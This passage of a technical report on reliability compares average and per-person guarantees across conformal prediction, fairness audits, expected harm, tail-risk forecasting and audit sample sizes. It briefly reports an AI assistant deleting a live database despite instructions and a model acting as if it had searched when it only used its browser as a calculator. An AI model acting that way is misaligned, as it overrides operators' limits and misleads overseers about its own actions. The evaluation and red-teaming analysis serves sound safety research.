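*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) objects that even a false-positive rate of 1% can mislead when members are rare. Suppose an attack identifies 10% of members and wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members. If half of the candidates are members, about 91% of its positive guesses are correct. If only one candidate in a thousand is a member, about 1% are correct. Carlini and colleagues prefer a measure that doesn't depend on the share of members, since auditors often don't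 know it. Requiring a lower false-positive rate addresses much of the objection. If the attack still identified 10% of members with a false-positive rate of 0.001%, about 91% of its positive guesses would be correct even with one member in a thousand.

The true-positive rate is still an average over members, so a small risk for every member can produce the same rate as certain identification of a few. To tell these cases apart, an auditor would have to retrain the model many times and attack the same records each time.

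### Prediction sets that are right for 90% of people

*Conformal prediction* is a method for adding a guarantee to the predictions of almost any model. It gives a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Statisticians call this probability the *coverage*.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the procedure with an image classifier, but it works the same way for a model that assigns probabilities to possible diagnoses. The developers set aside, say, 500 patients with known diagnoses who were not in the model's training data. For each patient, they compute a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. They then round 501 × 0.9 = 450.9 up to 451 and take the 451st smallest score. If this score is 0.85, the set for each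 new patient contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

The guarantee relies on *exchangeability*, which means that the new patient and the 500 earlier ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 501. The set contains the correct diagnosis if that score is one of the 451 smallest, which has a probability of 451/501, or just over 90%. The sets have 90% coverage even if the model is poor, but they may then be too large to be useful.

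Because the argument treats the new patient as a random draw from the population, the 90% is an average over people. Suppose the sets always contain the correct diagnosis for 80% of people, but only half the time for the other 20%. The coverage is

0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%

as promised. Yet for a patient in the smaller group, the set is no more dependable than a coin flip.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. Barber and colleagues point out that patients with a wrong prediction take no comfort from knowing that correct predictions for other patients keep the overall rate high.

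Coverage at an input x is what this report calls a pass rate, p(x), where an output passes if the set contains the correct answer. The randomness comes from the patients rather than the model, because two people with identical records can have different diagnoses. So even with a deterministic model, p(x) can be below 1.

The guarantee is also an average over which patients the developers happened to set aside, since a different 500 would have given a different cutoff. Angelopoulos and Bates show that with 1,000 patients set aside, actual coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%.

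### Why no method can promise 90% to every patient

Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage at every x without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues restate the result for numerical outcomes such as blood pressure. If a method guarantees this coverage at almost every x, for every possible distribution of the data, its prediction intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every x that has zero probability of recurring exactly.

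*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives a new proof that also covers outcomes with a limited range. For these outcomes, 90% coverage requires the expected size of the set to be at least 90% of the whole range. A method could do equally well by ignoring the patient and listing every possible outcome nine times in ten and none the tenth time.

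Detailed records never repeat exactly. If no earlier patient had exactly this age, weight and set of blood values, the data can't rule out that people with these values react differently from everyone else. A method that has to work for every distribution has to allow for that possibility.

The result doesn't apply to an input that has a positive probability of recurring, or if the statistician makes strong assumptions. If the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus normally distributed errors of constant spread, the textbook regression interval has exactly the promised coverage at every x, as Tibshirani and colleagues note. Under the weaker assumption that similar patients have similar outcomes, some methods approach the promised coverage as the data grows, but they don't guarantee it for any particular amount of data.

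*Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for estimating the mean outcome at a given x. For a pass-or-fail outcome, this mean is p(x). Testers of AI systems have an advantage over doctors in estimating it, because they can run a system on the same input a hundred times, whereas each patient has only one outcome.

### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

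A guarantee for groups is a compromise between an average over everyone and a guarantee for each person. Barber and colleagues considered prediction sets that must contain the true value for at least 95% of every subgroup that makes up 10% or more of the population. One way to achieve this is to use 99.5% prediction sets for everyone. These miss at most 0.5% of the population, so even if all the misses fall in one subgroup with a 10% share, they affect at most 5% of it. However, 99.5% sets can be extremely wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better if the guarantee has to hold for every such subgroup.

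The developers can avoid this by choosing the groups in advance and calibrating each one separately. In the earlier example, the sets would become smaller for the 80% and larger for the other 20%, and both groups would have 90% coverage. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) notes the drawback that each group has less calibration data. If 100 of the 500 patients belong to the smaller group, its coverage has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the group of 400. If a group has fewer than nine patients, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, so the only set with guaranteed 90% coverage is the list of all diagnoses.

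People also belong to several groups at once, for example by age and by sex. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) compared methods in simulations with four overlapping groups. Its method and an existing one achieved accurate coverage in the groups, while standard conformal prediction did worse.

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest checking how evenly a method works by measuring the coverage in each group and reporting the lowest, which would be 50% in the example. But this finds problems only in groups that someone thought to check. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) instead uses the variance of coverage across inputs.

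Knowing the variance in coverage across people, as well as the average, puts a much tighter limit on how many people could have low coverage. If developers know only that the average coverage is 90%, up to half of all people could have a coverage of 80% or less, by Markov's inequality. If they also know that the standard deviation across people is two percentage points, at most about 4% of people could, by Cantelli's inequality. In the example, the standard deviation is 20 points. The variance is difficult to estimate, and the paper's version for practical use assumes that an estimate of each input's coverage, with limited error, is already available.

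### Equal rates for groups and similar treatment for similar people

Many fairness tests compare group averages, such as the share of men and the share of women whom an employer invites to an interview. Others compare error rates, such as how often a model wrongly rejects qualified applicants from each group.

In 2011, Cynthia Dwork and four colleagues proposed a rule for individuals, that a system should treat similar people similarly. Let M(x) be the probabilities of the different decisions for person x, and let d(x, y) measure how different two people are in the respects that matter for the decision. The rule is

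D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The rule has the same structure as differential privacy, since it covers every pair and the only probability is over the system's own random choices.

A system can satisfy the group test and fail the individual one. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each are qualified. The employer interviews the 50 qualified men and 50 women chosen by lottery from all 100. Half of each group gets an interview, but a qualified man is certain to get one while an equally qualified woman has a 50% chance. The reverse can also happen. If the employer uses the same test score cutoff for everyone, people with the same score get the same treatment, but a group with lower average scores gets fewer interviews.

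The individual rule depends on the choice of d, and people can disagree about which applicants are similar. Models trained by the same procedure can also differ in which applicants they treat as similar. Cooper and colleagues, in their paper on machine learning and the law, imagine training many credit-scoring models this way. Some give two people clearly different scores, while others don't distinguish between them. Because there is no true credit score to compare with, no one can say which models are right.

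The rule also doesn't require similar people to get the same decision. The airline agent that approved a refund query in three attempts out of five treats identical customers equally under this rule, because it gives them the same chance of approval. Customers who are refused a refund are unlikely to think they were treated equally.

### The impact ratio in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, uses group averages to assess automated tools that substantially help employers decide whom to hire or promote. Before using such a tool, an employer needs an independent bias audit from the past year and must publish a summary of the results.

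The audit's main figure is the *impact ratio*, the selection rate of a category of people divided by that of the most selected category. If a tool recommends 240 of 600 men (40%) and 120 of 400 women (30%), the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. For tools that give scores instead of selecting people, auditors compare the share of each category that scores above the median. Under a long-standing federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

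The auditor has to calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations matter because averages can hide them:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants selected | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| Black applicants selected | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| Both | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 120 of 400 |

Every selection rate is 30% and every impact ratio is 1 when people are grouped by sex alone or by race alone. But when they are grouped by sex and race together, the impact ratio is only 0.5 for Black men and for white women.

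An impact ratio depends only on how many people the tool selects from each category, not on whether it selects the right ones. The employer who chose women by lottery would have a perfect ratio of 1. A language model that recommended different applicants each time it read the same résumés might also have a ratio of 1.

### When the choice of model decides the outcome

Individual decisions can be arbitrary even if each model is deterministic. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, tested this with COMPAS, a dataset about whether people commit another crime. They trained 101 models with the same method, each on a different random sample from the same training data, and used each one to make predictions about the same people. They repeated the experiment with ten different splits of the data into training and test sets.

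They measured *self-consistency*, the probability that two of these models agree about a person. The formula is the same as for agreement between two runs of an agent, so self-consistency ranges from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for complete agreement. For about half the people, self-consistency was below 0.7, meaning at least 18% of the models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter, it was about 0.5, so the prediction depended almost entirely on which model someone happened to pick.

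Group averages did not reveal this. The models' average error rates and self-consistency differed little between racial groups. The predictions were often arbitrary, but about equally so for each group. In Old Adult, another standard dataset, predictions were noticeably more arbitrary for men than for women.

Cooper and colleagues propose combining the models' votes and making no prediction if self-consistency is below a chosen level, such as 0.75. On Old Adult, this reduced the error rate from 17% to 8% for the people who still got a prediction. The error rate for the others would have been close to 40%. But many people may then need another kind of decision, and on COMPAS almost half would. A variant that first averages over groups of models declines fewer cases but makes more errors.

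The researchers also found, unexpectedly, that most differences in error rates between groups nearly disappeared when they averaged over many models. On COMPAS, the difference in false-positive rates between white and non-white people was between 1.8 and 3 percentage points. Differences were similarly small in mortgage data with 244,107 examples from New York and 576,978 from Texas. Old Adult was one of only two exceptions. They conclude that earlier researchers, who often tested only a handful of models, may have mistaken random variation for unfairness.

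This doesn't show that any particular model is fair. Suppose half of the models have an error rate ten points higher for group A than for group B, and the other half have the reverse. The average difference is zero, but every model is unfair, and each person is subject to only one of them. The researchers report that individual models had very different error rates for the groups. Their averages are therefore reassuring only if the developer deploys the combined vote.

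Later work has partly supported the finding. According to Cooper and colleagues, Ko and others found that fairness also emerges when developers combine several deep neural networks. But Carol Long and colleagues reported in 2023 that adjusting models to equalize group rates can make them disagree more about individuals, and that this disagreement isn't visible in good group figures.

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman question whether arbitrariness is wrong in itself. They argue that the problem is arbitrariness that systematically excludes the same person from many opportunities. Suppose a qualified applicant has a 50% chance of being rejected by a randomly trained model. If ten employers use ten independent models, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is about 0.1%. If they all use the same model, the chance is 50%. On this view, a deterministic model can be worse than a random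 one, because it repeats its mistake for every employer.

### Why the fields chose differently

| Method | What varies | Who gets the guarantee or test |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Noise that the designer adds | Every person in every dataset |
| Conformal prediction | Which people arrive and what happens to them | The population on average, or groups chosen in advance |
| Impact ratio | Which applicants the tool selects | Each category on average |

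Privacy researchers can prove a bound that holds for every person, without knowing anything about the people in the dataset, because they design the noise and know its exact probabilities. In conformal prediction, no one knows the probabilities of each patient's outcomes. An auditor under Local Law 144 usually has only records of past selections, in which each applicant appears once. The auditor can use these records to compare groups but not to find out how the tool would have treated the same applicant in another run.

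The guarantees also differ in what they limit. Differential privacy limits only the effect of a person's own record. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise the premiums of a smoker who never took part, and this doesn't violate differential privacy. Conformal coverage and impact ratios concern results that matter to people more directly, such as a correct diagnosis or a job interview, but only as averages.

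All three methods work less well for small groups. Differential privacy protects everyone equally, but the noise distorts small counts most. With ε = 1, the noise that analysts usually add to a count has a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is negligible for a count of 10,000 patients but large for a count of three. Calibrating each group separately gives small groups wide or even useless prediction sets. Under New York's rules, an auditor may omit a category from the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data.

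## When an average is enough and when rare failures decide

Whether a guarantee on average is good enough depends largely on how much harm a failure does. If the refund assistant wrongly refunds an $80 jacket, the shop loses $80. But if an agent with access to the shop's servers deletes the only copy of the order records, the shop may have to close. Rabanser and colleagues cite a real case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

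### Expected harm

The *expected harm* of a run is the sum of each possible failure's probability multiplied by the damage it would do. If the assistant handles 10,000 requests a month and wrongly pays $80 for a late return in 0.2% of them, the expected harm is 16 cents per request, or $1,600 a month. If human staff make the same mistake in 0.5% of cases, those mistakes cost the shop $4,000 a month. The shop is better off with the assistant, even though it sometimes pays for a late return.

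The calculation works because these harms are small, the shop can absorb them, and twenty wrong refunds are twenty times as bad as one, whichever requests they come from. A manager who insisted that no refund ever be wrong would have to reject the assistant, the staff, and every other way of processing refunds. No doctor or accountant avoids all errors either. Even in aviation, the US regulator's target is a rate of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues.

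The damage also depends on whether anyone checks the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes partly because programmers review the code.

### Low stakes and high stakes

In *Low-stakes alignment*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behavior over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system.

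In his formal version, ρ is the most that any single decision can change the outcome, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results. The goal is that over T decisions, the system's total loss compared with a well-behaved system grows no faster than

ρk√T

The loss per decision then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. With a hundred times as many decisions, the total loss can be ten times as large, but the loss per decision falls to a tenth.

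The product ρk is the most damage the system can do before anyone corrects it. If a wrong refund costs at most $200 and the shop can fix the assistant within 500 requests, ρk is $100,000. That loss could ruin a small shop but would hardly affect a national retailer, so the same assistant can be high-stakes for one operator and low-stakes for another. An operator can lower the stakes by detecting errors sooner. If an agent can delete the order records, ρ is the value of the whole business, and retraining the agent afterwards doesn't undo the loss.

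Christiano proposes the low-stakes case as a research problem and doesn't claim that AI is generally low-stakes. He also warns that things can get worse in thousands of small steps that people don't understand. An average doesn't protect against this if the criterion doesn't measure the harm in each step.

An average can mislead when harm is irreversible, even if the harm has a dollar value. Suppose an agent saves a firm $50 per job, but each job carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $300,000 loss that would close the firm. The expected harm is $30 per job, so the firm gains $20 per job on average. But it has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 jobs. The $20 gain is an average over futures in which the firm survives and futures in which it closes, and the firm will experience only one of them.

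An insurer that covers thousands of such firms could come much closer to the average, and each firm might be willing to pay $35 per job for cover. But insurance only helps with losses that money can make up for. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that nothing can substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. The insurer also relies on the firms not all failing at once.

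### A million runs

As with pass@k, the chance of at least one failure in n independent runs is 1 minus the chance that there are none. If each run fails with probability ε, this is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

and the expected number of failures is nε. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Runs | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
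| 10,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | almost 100% |

The chance of at least one failure in n independent queries, each with failure probability ε, is about nε when nε is small, but falls noticeably below nε as nε approaches 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this approximation for a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The paper puts the daily chance of at least one harmful answer at 1, but it is about 63%. The model would produce one harmful answer a day on average and none on about 37% of days.

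Over a million requests, small differences between high scores matter. A model that is right 99.9% of the time makes 1,000 mistakes, and one that is right 99.999% of the time makes ten. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared small models on many variants of school mathematics problems. On one type of problem, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had failure rates of 0.0254% and 0.0614%, or 254 and 614 failures per million, but either model would average less than one failure on a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

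An average can be enough even at large scale. If each run gets a randomly drawn input, its chance of failing is the average failure rate, however unevenly the failures are spread over inputs. A developer who knows that this rate is 1 in 10,000 can predict about 100 failures per million runs and plan for them. But the average doesn't show who will suffer these failures or whether they will happen together.

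### Failures that hit the same people, or everyone at once

Kim and colleagues found that failures were far from random. For each of the three models, there was a type of problem in which a single value accounted for 81% to 86% of the failures. On one type of problem, for instance, 82% of one model's mistakes occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. The researchers' method accentuates this pattern because they took a majority vote over 16 or more answers, which removes most random errors and leaves the repeated ones. Still, someone whose work often involves such a fraction would get most of the failures. An expected-harm calculation counts ten losses for one customer the same as one loss for each of ten customers, unless it gives extra weight to repeated losses.

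The same people can also lose out across many organizations. For example, ten employers may all reject the same job applicant because they use the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes earlier work on this problem. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would.

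A shared model can also fail for many users at once. Suppose a misleading refund request circulates online and reaches 1,000 shops that use the same assistant. If the assistant is like system A, which fails 5% of the time on every input, about 50 shops pay the refund. If it is like system B, which always fails on 5% of inputs and never on the rest, there is a 95% chance that no shop pays and a 5% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number is 50 in both cases. System B's consistency across runs makes it easier to repair, but it also means that all the shops fail together.

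Most systems are somewhere in between. Let η be the average failure rate and r the correlation between two runs on the same input, which is the intraclass correlation coefficient from the comparison of systems A and B. If n shops receive the same randomly chosen request, the variance of the share that fail is

η(1 − η) × [r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding shops shrinks only the second term. With η = 5%, r = 0 and 1,000 shops, the standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points. With r = 0.1 it is about 7 points, and adding more shops barely lowers it. An insurer therefore can't remove this risk by signing up more customers who use the same model.

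*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes a shared model's errors as perfectly correlated, which is true only if the model always gives the same verdict on the same input. Correlation can also reduce some risks. In the example, the chance that at least one shop pays is almost 100% with system A and only 5% with system B. Independent failures are more dangerous when a single failure does all the damage, as when any shop could leak a shared password.

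Using several models may not prevent them from failing together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists dependence on a handful of model providers among the sources of *accumulation risk*, the risk that many insured customers claim at once. It suggests that the risk within one provider is lower because providers maintain several model families that fail in different ways. However, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated with each other than two weak models from the same company. Whether this holds outside simulated markets is unknown, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence of correlated failures in deployed systems as limited.

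### Averages change when people do

The refund assistant's average changed with its mix of requests. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, 2026) found that their estimates of rare behavior also varied substantially between sets of prompts, and they warn readers not to treat the figures as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in use. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase harmful requests, without trying to trick the model under test, the probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude.

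People also react to what a system does. The refund assistant wrongly pays a late return in 10% of runs, so a customer who asks seven times has a 52% chance of getting the money, and one who asks 22 times has a 90% chance. The failure rate per run is still 10%. But if successful customers tell others what they wrote, those wordings become more common and the average rises too. A test on last month's requests would miss both effects.

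Repetition had a large effect when Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small, safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once at temperature zero. When it answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

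Some of this increase may come from the grader, which is another language model. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if every answer were harmless. But if the grader makes equally many such errors on every model, Olmo's result implies that they could explain at most about 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points.

### Forecasting rare behavior from a small test

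In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict rare failures before release, using tests much smaller than the deployment. A query has some probability of producing a bad answer even if it doesn't produce one during the test. The researchers estimated this probability for each query and studied how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases.

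Let Q(n) be the threshold such that only one query in n has a probability above it. In a test of 1,000 queries, the ten highest probabilities run from about Q(100) to Q(1,000). The method assumes that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. A plot of log(−log Q(n)) against log n is then a straight line, so the researchers fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it to larger n.

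For example, suppose Q(100) is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, and Q(1,000) is e⁻⁷, or about 1 in 1,100. The exponent has shrunk from 10 to 7, a factor of 0.7. Applying the same factor again gives e⁻⁴·⁹ for Q(10,000), about 1 in 134, and e⁻³·⁴³ for Q(100,000), about 1 in 31. By this forecast, the worst of 100,000 queries would produce the behavior about 3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for the worst query in the test.

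The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer across all queries. This chance can be high even if no single query is likely to produce one, because many small probabilities add up.

In tests on Anthropic's models, forecasts of how likely the worst query was to elicit harmful information were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by an average factor of at least about 3,000. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was under 0.02.

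The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in use, and that the extreme values continue smoothly along the line, with what statisticians call a Gumbel-type tail. The second assumption fails if a separate group of inputs behaves differently from the rest. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains a phrase that makes the model fail every time. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly include none of these, so its ten highest values would not reflect them. The concentrated failures that Kim and colleagues found suggest that such groups may exist. The method's forecasts were also tested over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would take six.

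Angell and colleagues later predicted the worst case on unseen queries from direct estimates of how likely harmful answers were. Jones and colleagues had mostly used the probability of one specific text instead. The new predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers randomly split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests into two sets, so most of the "unseen" queries were probably paraphrases of requests in the first set.

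*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) tests a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehavior. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a behavior in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

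Overall, these forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, although they did better for rates that changed by at least half. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service rather than from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million.

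### Why three successes in ten can be enough

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported an Anthropic model's results in a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The institute called it the first model to solve the simulation and concluded that it was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems once it had network access. In May, a newer version completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation in 3 of 10, and the institute counted the second simulation as completed too (quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

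An assistant that handled only 3 in 10 refund requests correctly would be useless. The same success rate is alarming in a cyberattack because an attacker may need only one success. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 97%. The attacker can ignore the failures, so pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits this case. Every refund result matters to the customer and the business, so pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, is the better measure there.

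The same probability can describe both a protection and the danger it guards against. If a model refuses a harmful request in 99% of runs, it answers in 1%. "It refuses" is a reasonable description for someone who asks once, but over 100 independent attempts the chance of at least one answer is 63%. A protection therefore needs a failure rate far below 1/k, where k is the number of attempts people will make. A dangerous ability becomes a concern once its success rate approaches 1/k for the number of attempts an attacker can make. This is a stricter standard than saying the model "can" do something, which would be true even if it succeeded once in a trillion runs.

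The consequences of a wrong conclusion also differ. Companies may take unnecessary precautions if testers wrongly report that a model can carry out an attack, but they may be unprepared if testers wrongly report that it can't. Failed attempts are weak evidence of inability, because a model may do better with more resources. The AI Security Institute found that performance was still improving at the largest amount of computing power it tried.

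"At least once" is a less suitable measure when a failed attempt has consequences for the attacker. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Suppose defenders detect half of all failed attempts and then shut the attacker out for good. With a 30% success rate per attempt, the chance of eventual success is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46%. If they detect every failed attempt, the chance falls to 30%. The success rate of a single attempt therefore matters again against a well-defended network, and the institute says it can't be sure that the model would succeed there.

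### Safety scores that are themselves averages

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare catastrophes. They treat any decline in safety as violating a hard constraint, so better consistency can't compensate for it.

Yet their separate safety score is a form of expected harm:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

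Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of runs, the paper's example of a hidden risk, scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs gets the same score, 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. Scoring safety separately stops other qualities from hiding a catastrophe, but rare catastrophes and more frequent minor violations can still get the same safety score.

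Someone who favors expected harm could reply that the problem is the severity scale, not the averaging. With realistic costs, such as $10 for a minor violation and $1 million for a catastrophe, the expected harm per run is 40 cents for one agent and $10,000 for the other.

This reply is correct if the costs and probabilities are known. But they are usually least certain for the worst failures. If the probability of a million-dollar catastrophe is somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, the expected harm could be anywhere from $10 to $1,000 per run. A limit on the probability of catastrophe, like the one in aviation, avoids putting a price on lost lives, although someone still has to estimate the probability.

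Rabanser and colleagues also count violations at each level of severity. These counts are more useful than their single score, which can hide a serious violation among minor ones. In their customer service tests, serious violations were rare among the newest models. The most common type of violation in every model was an incorrect charge or refund.

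## What a finite audit can establish

An auditor counts violations in a limited number of runs and has to judge from them how the system will behave in future runs. If the claim is that the refund assistant never pays for a late return, one wrong payment refutes it, but a thousand correct runs don't prove it, because the next run could still fail.

A single failure reveals much less about an average. Suppose the assistant fails once in 299 runs on randomly drawn requests. The 95% confidence interval for its average failure rate extends from about 0.008% to almost 2%, so a developer who claims a rate below 1% could be right or wrong.

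### What a test without failures supports

Suppose an auditor draws n inputs at random from the input distribution and runs each of them once. If the average failure rate is η, all n runs pass with probability

(1 − η)ⁿ

A system that fails at a rate of η = 1% has a probability of (1 − η)^n of passing n independent runs, which is just under 5% for n = 299. A system with a higher failure rate is even less likely to pass them all. So if an auditor certifies "below 1%" only after 299 clean runs, 95% confidence means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of being certified.

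Setting (1 − η)ⁿ equal to α and solving for η gives the bound for a confidence level of 1 − α:

η < 1 − α^(1/n)

If a system shows no failures in n independent trials, the upper bound on its failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the formula for this bound to agents trained by trial and error and finds that about 45 attempts without a failure support a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence.

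Showing with 95% confidence that the assistant fails in less than 0.1% of runs takes 2,995 runs without a failure. Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes about ten times as many, 29,956. If the assistant fails on average once in 10,000 runs, an audit of 1,000 runs finds no failures about 90% of the time.

The inputs have to be fresh random draws. If the auditor runs one request 299 times, the bound applies only to that request. *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) points out that even with fresh draws, the bound limits the average risk, not the risk of the worst prompt.

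An auditor can also use a test that allows some failures. Supporting a claim of "below 1%" takes 473 runs if the test allows one failure and 628 if it allows two. But the auditor has to choose the plan in advance. If an auditor plans 299 runs, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 473, the system gets a second chance to pass, and the probability of wrongly certifying a system with a 1% failure rate rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

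*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's beliefs. Its figures are consistent with comparing a harm rate of 1% to one of 0.5%. A clean result on 138 prompts doubles the odds in favor of the lower rate, and a clean result on 458 prompts multiplies those odds by ten. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for both tests. But if the two rates were 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, a clean result on all 520 requests would raise the odds by less than 3%.

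Claims about each input require many more runs. To support "below 1%" for each of 100 requests, the auditor needs 299 clean runs per request, or 29,900 in total. Even this is too few if the auditor publishes a list of the requests that passed. If all 100 requests failed 1% of the time, about five would get onto the list by luck. For all 100 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each request can have at most a 0.05% chance of passing by luck, which takes 757 runs per request. The original 299 are enough if the auditor certifies either all 100 requests or none, because a single request that fails at least 1% of the time then leaves at most a 5% chance of certification.

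### The auditor's luck and the system's

When an audit finds that a system's failure rate is "below 1% with 95% confidence", the 95% means that the audit would pass a system that doesn't meet the 1% limit at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular system meets the limit. If developers submitted only bad systems, the auditor would rarely issue a certificate, but every certificate issued would be wrong.

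The distinction is clearer in a *risk-limiting audit* of an election, where officials check a reported result against a random sample of paper ballots. They keep sampling until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. With a risk limit of 5%, a wrong result has at most a 5% chance of passing the audit. A ballot doesn't change when someone rereads it, so all of the chance comes from which ballots the officials pick.

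*A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) recommends separating the randomness of the audit from any randomness in the voting system. It describes a weak audit in which officials compare one randomly chosen ballot with its electronic scan. If the software has altered 1% of the scans, this audit has a 1% chance of detecting an alteration. The voting system would still meet an older standard, which requires only that officials *can* detect a change in the outcome. The paper therefore also defines a version of the standard with a minimum probability of detection. Comparing 299 random ballots would raise the chance of detection in this example to 95%, by the same arithmetic as for the refund assistant.

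The result of auditing a stochastic AI system usually depends on both the auditor's random choice of inputs and the system's random sampling of tokens. If the system is deterministic, only the choice of inputs is random, and if the auditor runs a single input many times, only the system's behavior is random. When two auditors get different results, they can tell which source of randomness was responsible only if they recorded their inputs and can run them again.

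### More runs or more inputs

Auditors who want to estimate an average have to decide whether to spend their budget on new inputs or on repeated runs. Suppose they draw m inputs and run each one k times. For a given input, the share of passes varies around p(x) with a variance of p(1 − p)/k. The pass rate p(x) also varies from input to input. The two variances add up, and averaging over m independent inputs divides their sum by m:

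Var(estimate) = Var(p(x))/m + E[p(1 − p)]/(mk)

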